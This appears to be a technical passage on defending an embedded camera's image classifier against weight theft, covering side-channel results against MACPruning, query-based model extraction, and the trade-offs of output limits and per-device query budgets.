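| Set-up | Weights recovered |
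|---|---|
| No defence | 34 of 35 |
| MACPruning, ordinary attack | 3 of 25 important weights |
| MACPruning, with the new method | 24 of 25 important weights |

Casalino and colleagues used fewer than 50,000 measurements, which the example camera could produce in about 16 hours. They tested only part of the first layer of a small network, and assumed that the attacker already knew the preceding weights. The results are therefore strong evidence against MACPruning, but don't demonstrate a complete theft. Casalino and colleagues argue that removing the branches from the code would not fix MACPruning, because processing a pixel would still look different from skipping it.

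A maker who expects skilled physical attacks may do better with a different chip. *New Arm IP Helps Protect IoT Devices from Increasingly Prevalent Physical Threats* (Williamson, 2018) announced the Cortex-M35P, which combines TrustZone-M-style isolation with protection against physical attacks. On an existing chip, the maker can at least limit how many classifications an attacker can measure and have the engine read images only from the camera. The attacker would then have to feed chosen images through the sensor or its wiring.

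### What the answers give away

An application that is allowed to query the classifier can learn about its weights from the answers alone. Suppose a tiny model calculates *y* = 3*x* + 2 and returns *y* exactly. An input of 0 gives 2 and an input of 1 gives 5, so two queries are enough to work out the 3 and the 2 in the formula. A ReLU network behaves like many such formulas, each covering a different region of inputs, and the points where one formula changes to another reveal the weights of individual neurons.

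Full scores make this much easier than a bare label. With a precise score for every class, the step counter can measure how a small change to the image affects each one. Most small changes don't alter the label "staircase", so if the step counter receives only that, it gets information only when the label changes.

A simple calculation shows how much the output format matters. The example model has 78,208 bytes, or 625,664 bits. If every bit is unpredictable and affects the answers, an exact copy needs at least this many queries:

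minimum queries = bits in the model ÷ bits in each answer

| Answer, for ten classes | Bits per answer | Minimum queries | Time at 1.16 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten 32-bit scores | 320 | 1,956 | 38 minutes |
| Ten 8-bit scores | 80 | 7,821 | 2.5 hours |
| One label | 3.3 | About 188,000 | 2.5 days |

Known attacks need far more queries than this minimum. Coqueret and colleagues describe an attack by Carlini and colleagues that used about 228,000 queries (2¹⁷·⁸) to recover 1,110 parameters almost exactly. Joud and colleagues mention an attack on a network with about 100,000 parameters that took roughly three million queries (2²¹·⁵). At the example camera's speed, the first attack would take three days and the second 40 days.

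Both used precise scores from simple, fully connected networks. Later work by Carlini and colleagues needed only labels but was still limited to fully connected networks. Qaiss and colleagues note that such attacks typically rely on 64-bit arithmetic and do not work on their larger 16-bit image networks. The weights of an 8-bit image classifier are therefore harder to recover exactly through queries alone.

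But the attacker doesn't need the exact weights. They can have the camera label a large collection of images, then train a new network on those labels. The minimum in the table doesn't apply to such a copy. Its quality depends on the images, the number of queries, and whether the attacker can start from a public model. With few queries, Li and colleagues got only a poor copy of a fully hidden ResNet18, which favours strict query limits.

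The owner can also round the scores or add random noise to them, which Coqueret and colleagues expect to make extraction take more work. The noise should stay the same when an application repeats an image. Otherwise the application could average 100 answers and reduce the noise by a factor of ten.

Limiting the output also affects legitimate applications. A navigation aid for a blind user, for example, needs some measure of the classifier's confidence that there is a staircase ahead. The camera could return a label when its score is above a threshold and "unsure" otherwise. This gives the application most of what it needs, but reveals one more boundary to an attacker than labels alone would.

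None of these limits stops an attacker who also holds the device. Coqueret and colleagues got the information they needed from electromagnetic signals, so hiding the scores would not have stopped them.

### Query budgets on the example camera

At 1.16 seconds per classification, the camera can answer about 74,000 queries a day. The slow processor itself limits the query rate, but only loosely. Collecting the 188,000 labels in the earlier calculation would take less than three days.

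A query budget can lower the limit, but honest users also need many queries. The next table uses the 228,000 queries in Carlini and colleagues' attack as a reference point. This classifier has a different structure and may take more queries to copy exactly or fewer to copy roughly.

| Daily budget per camera | Honest use it allows | One camera reaches 228,000 in | 100 cameras reach it in |
|---|---|---|---|
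| None | Continuous classification | 3 days | 44 minutes |
| 8,640 | One image every 10 seconds | 26 days | 6 hours |
| 1,440 | One image a minute | 5 months | 1.6 days |
| 100 | One image every 14 minutes | 6 years | 23 days |

Collusion is the main weakness of a query budget that each camera enforces separately. All the cameras carry the same weights, so attackers can divide their queries among many cameras and combine the answers without exceeding any one camera's budget. They don't have to buy the cameras if they can publish a popular application, because it can send a few queries from each customer's camera. The model's owner could have the cameras report their query counts, but each count might look normal, and inspecting the images would invade users' privacy.

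Giving different cameras slightly different models would make combining their answers less accurate, though the models would still behave mostly alike. It would also multiply the work of training, testing and updating them.

If all applications share one allowance of 1,440 queries, the step counter can use it up and leave nothing for the others. The camera could prevent this by giving each of three applications 480 queries. But a developer could publish three applications and pool their answers, so the limit should apply to the developer's signing key rather than to each application. The Secure world still needs to enforce a total for the whole device, in case an attacker takes over the operating system.

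The Secure world also has to store the count where a restart can't reset it. Writing to flash after every query would wear it out, so the camera could record 100 queries as used in advance and then answer them without writing to flash again. A user who restarts the camera would lose at most 100 queries. A daily budget also needs a clock that the operating system can't move forward. VECODI needs no clock because it enforces a total allowance that the owner signs, but the owner then has to renew it.

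A lifetime limit on queries is no easier to set. A user who classifies one image a minute makes more than a million queries in two years, and any limit that allows this also allows an attacker to make the 228,000 queries four times. The number of queries alone therefore can't distinguish an attacker from a legitimate user, although the attacker will usually want answers sooner and for more varied images.

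When the budget runs out, slowing the answers down does less harm than refusing them, but even a delay could be dangerous in a navigation aid or a heart monitor. For these devices, the maker could allow unlimited classifications but restrict what leaves the Secure world. A heart monitor could analyse every beat but report only alarms, so an application would receive a few answers a week instead of thousands a day.
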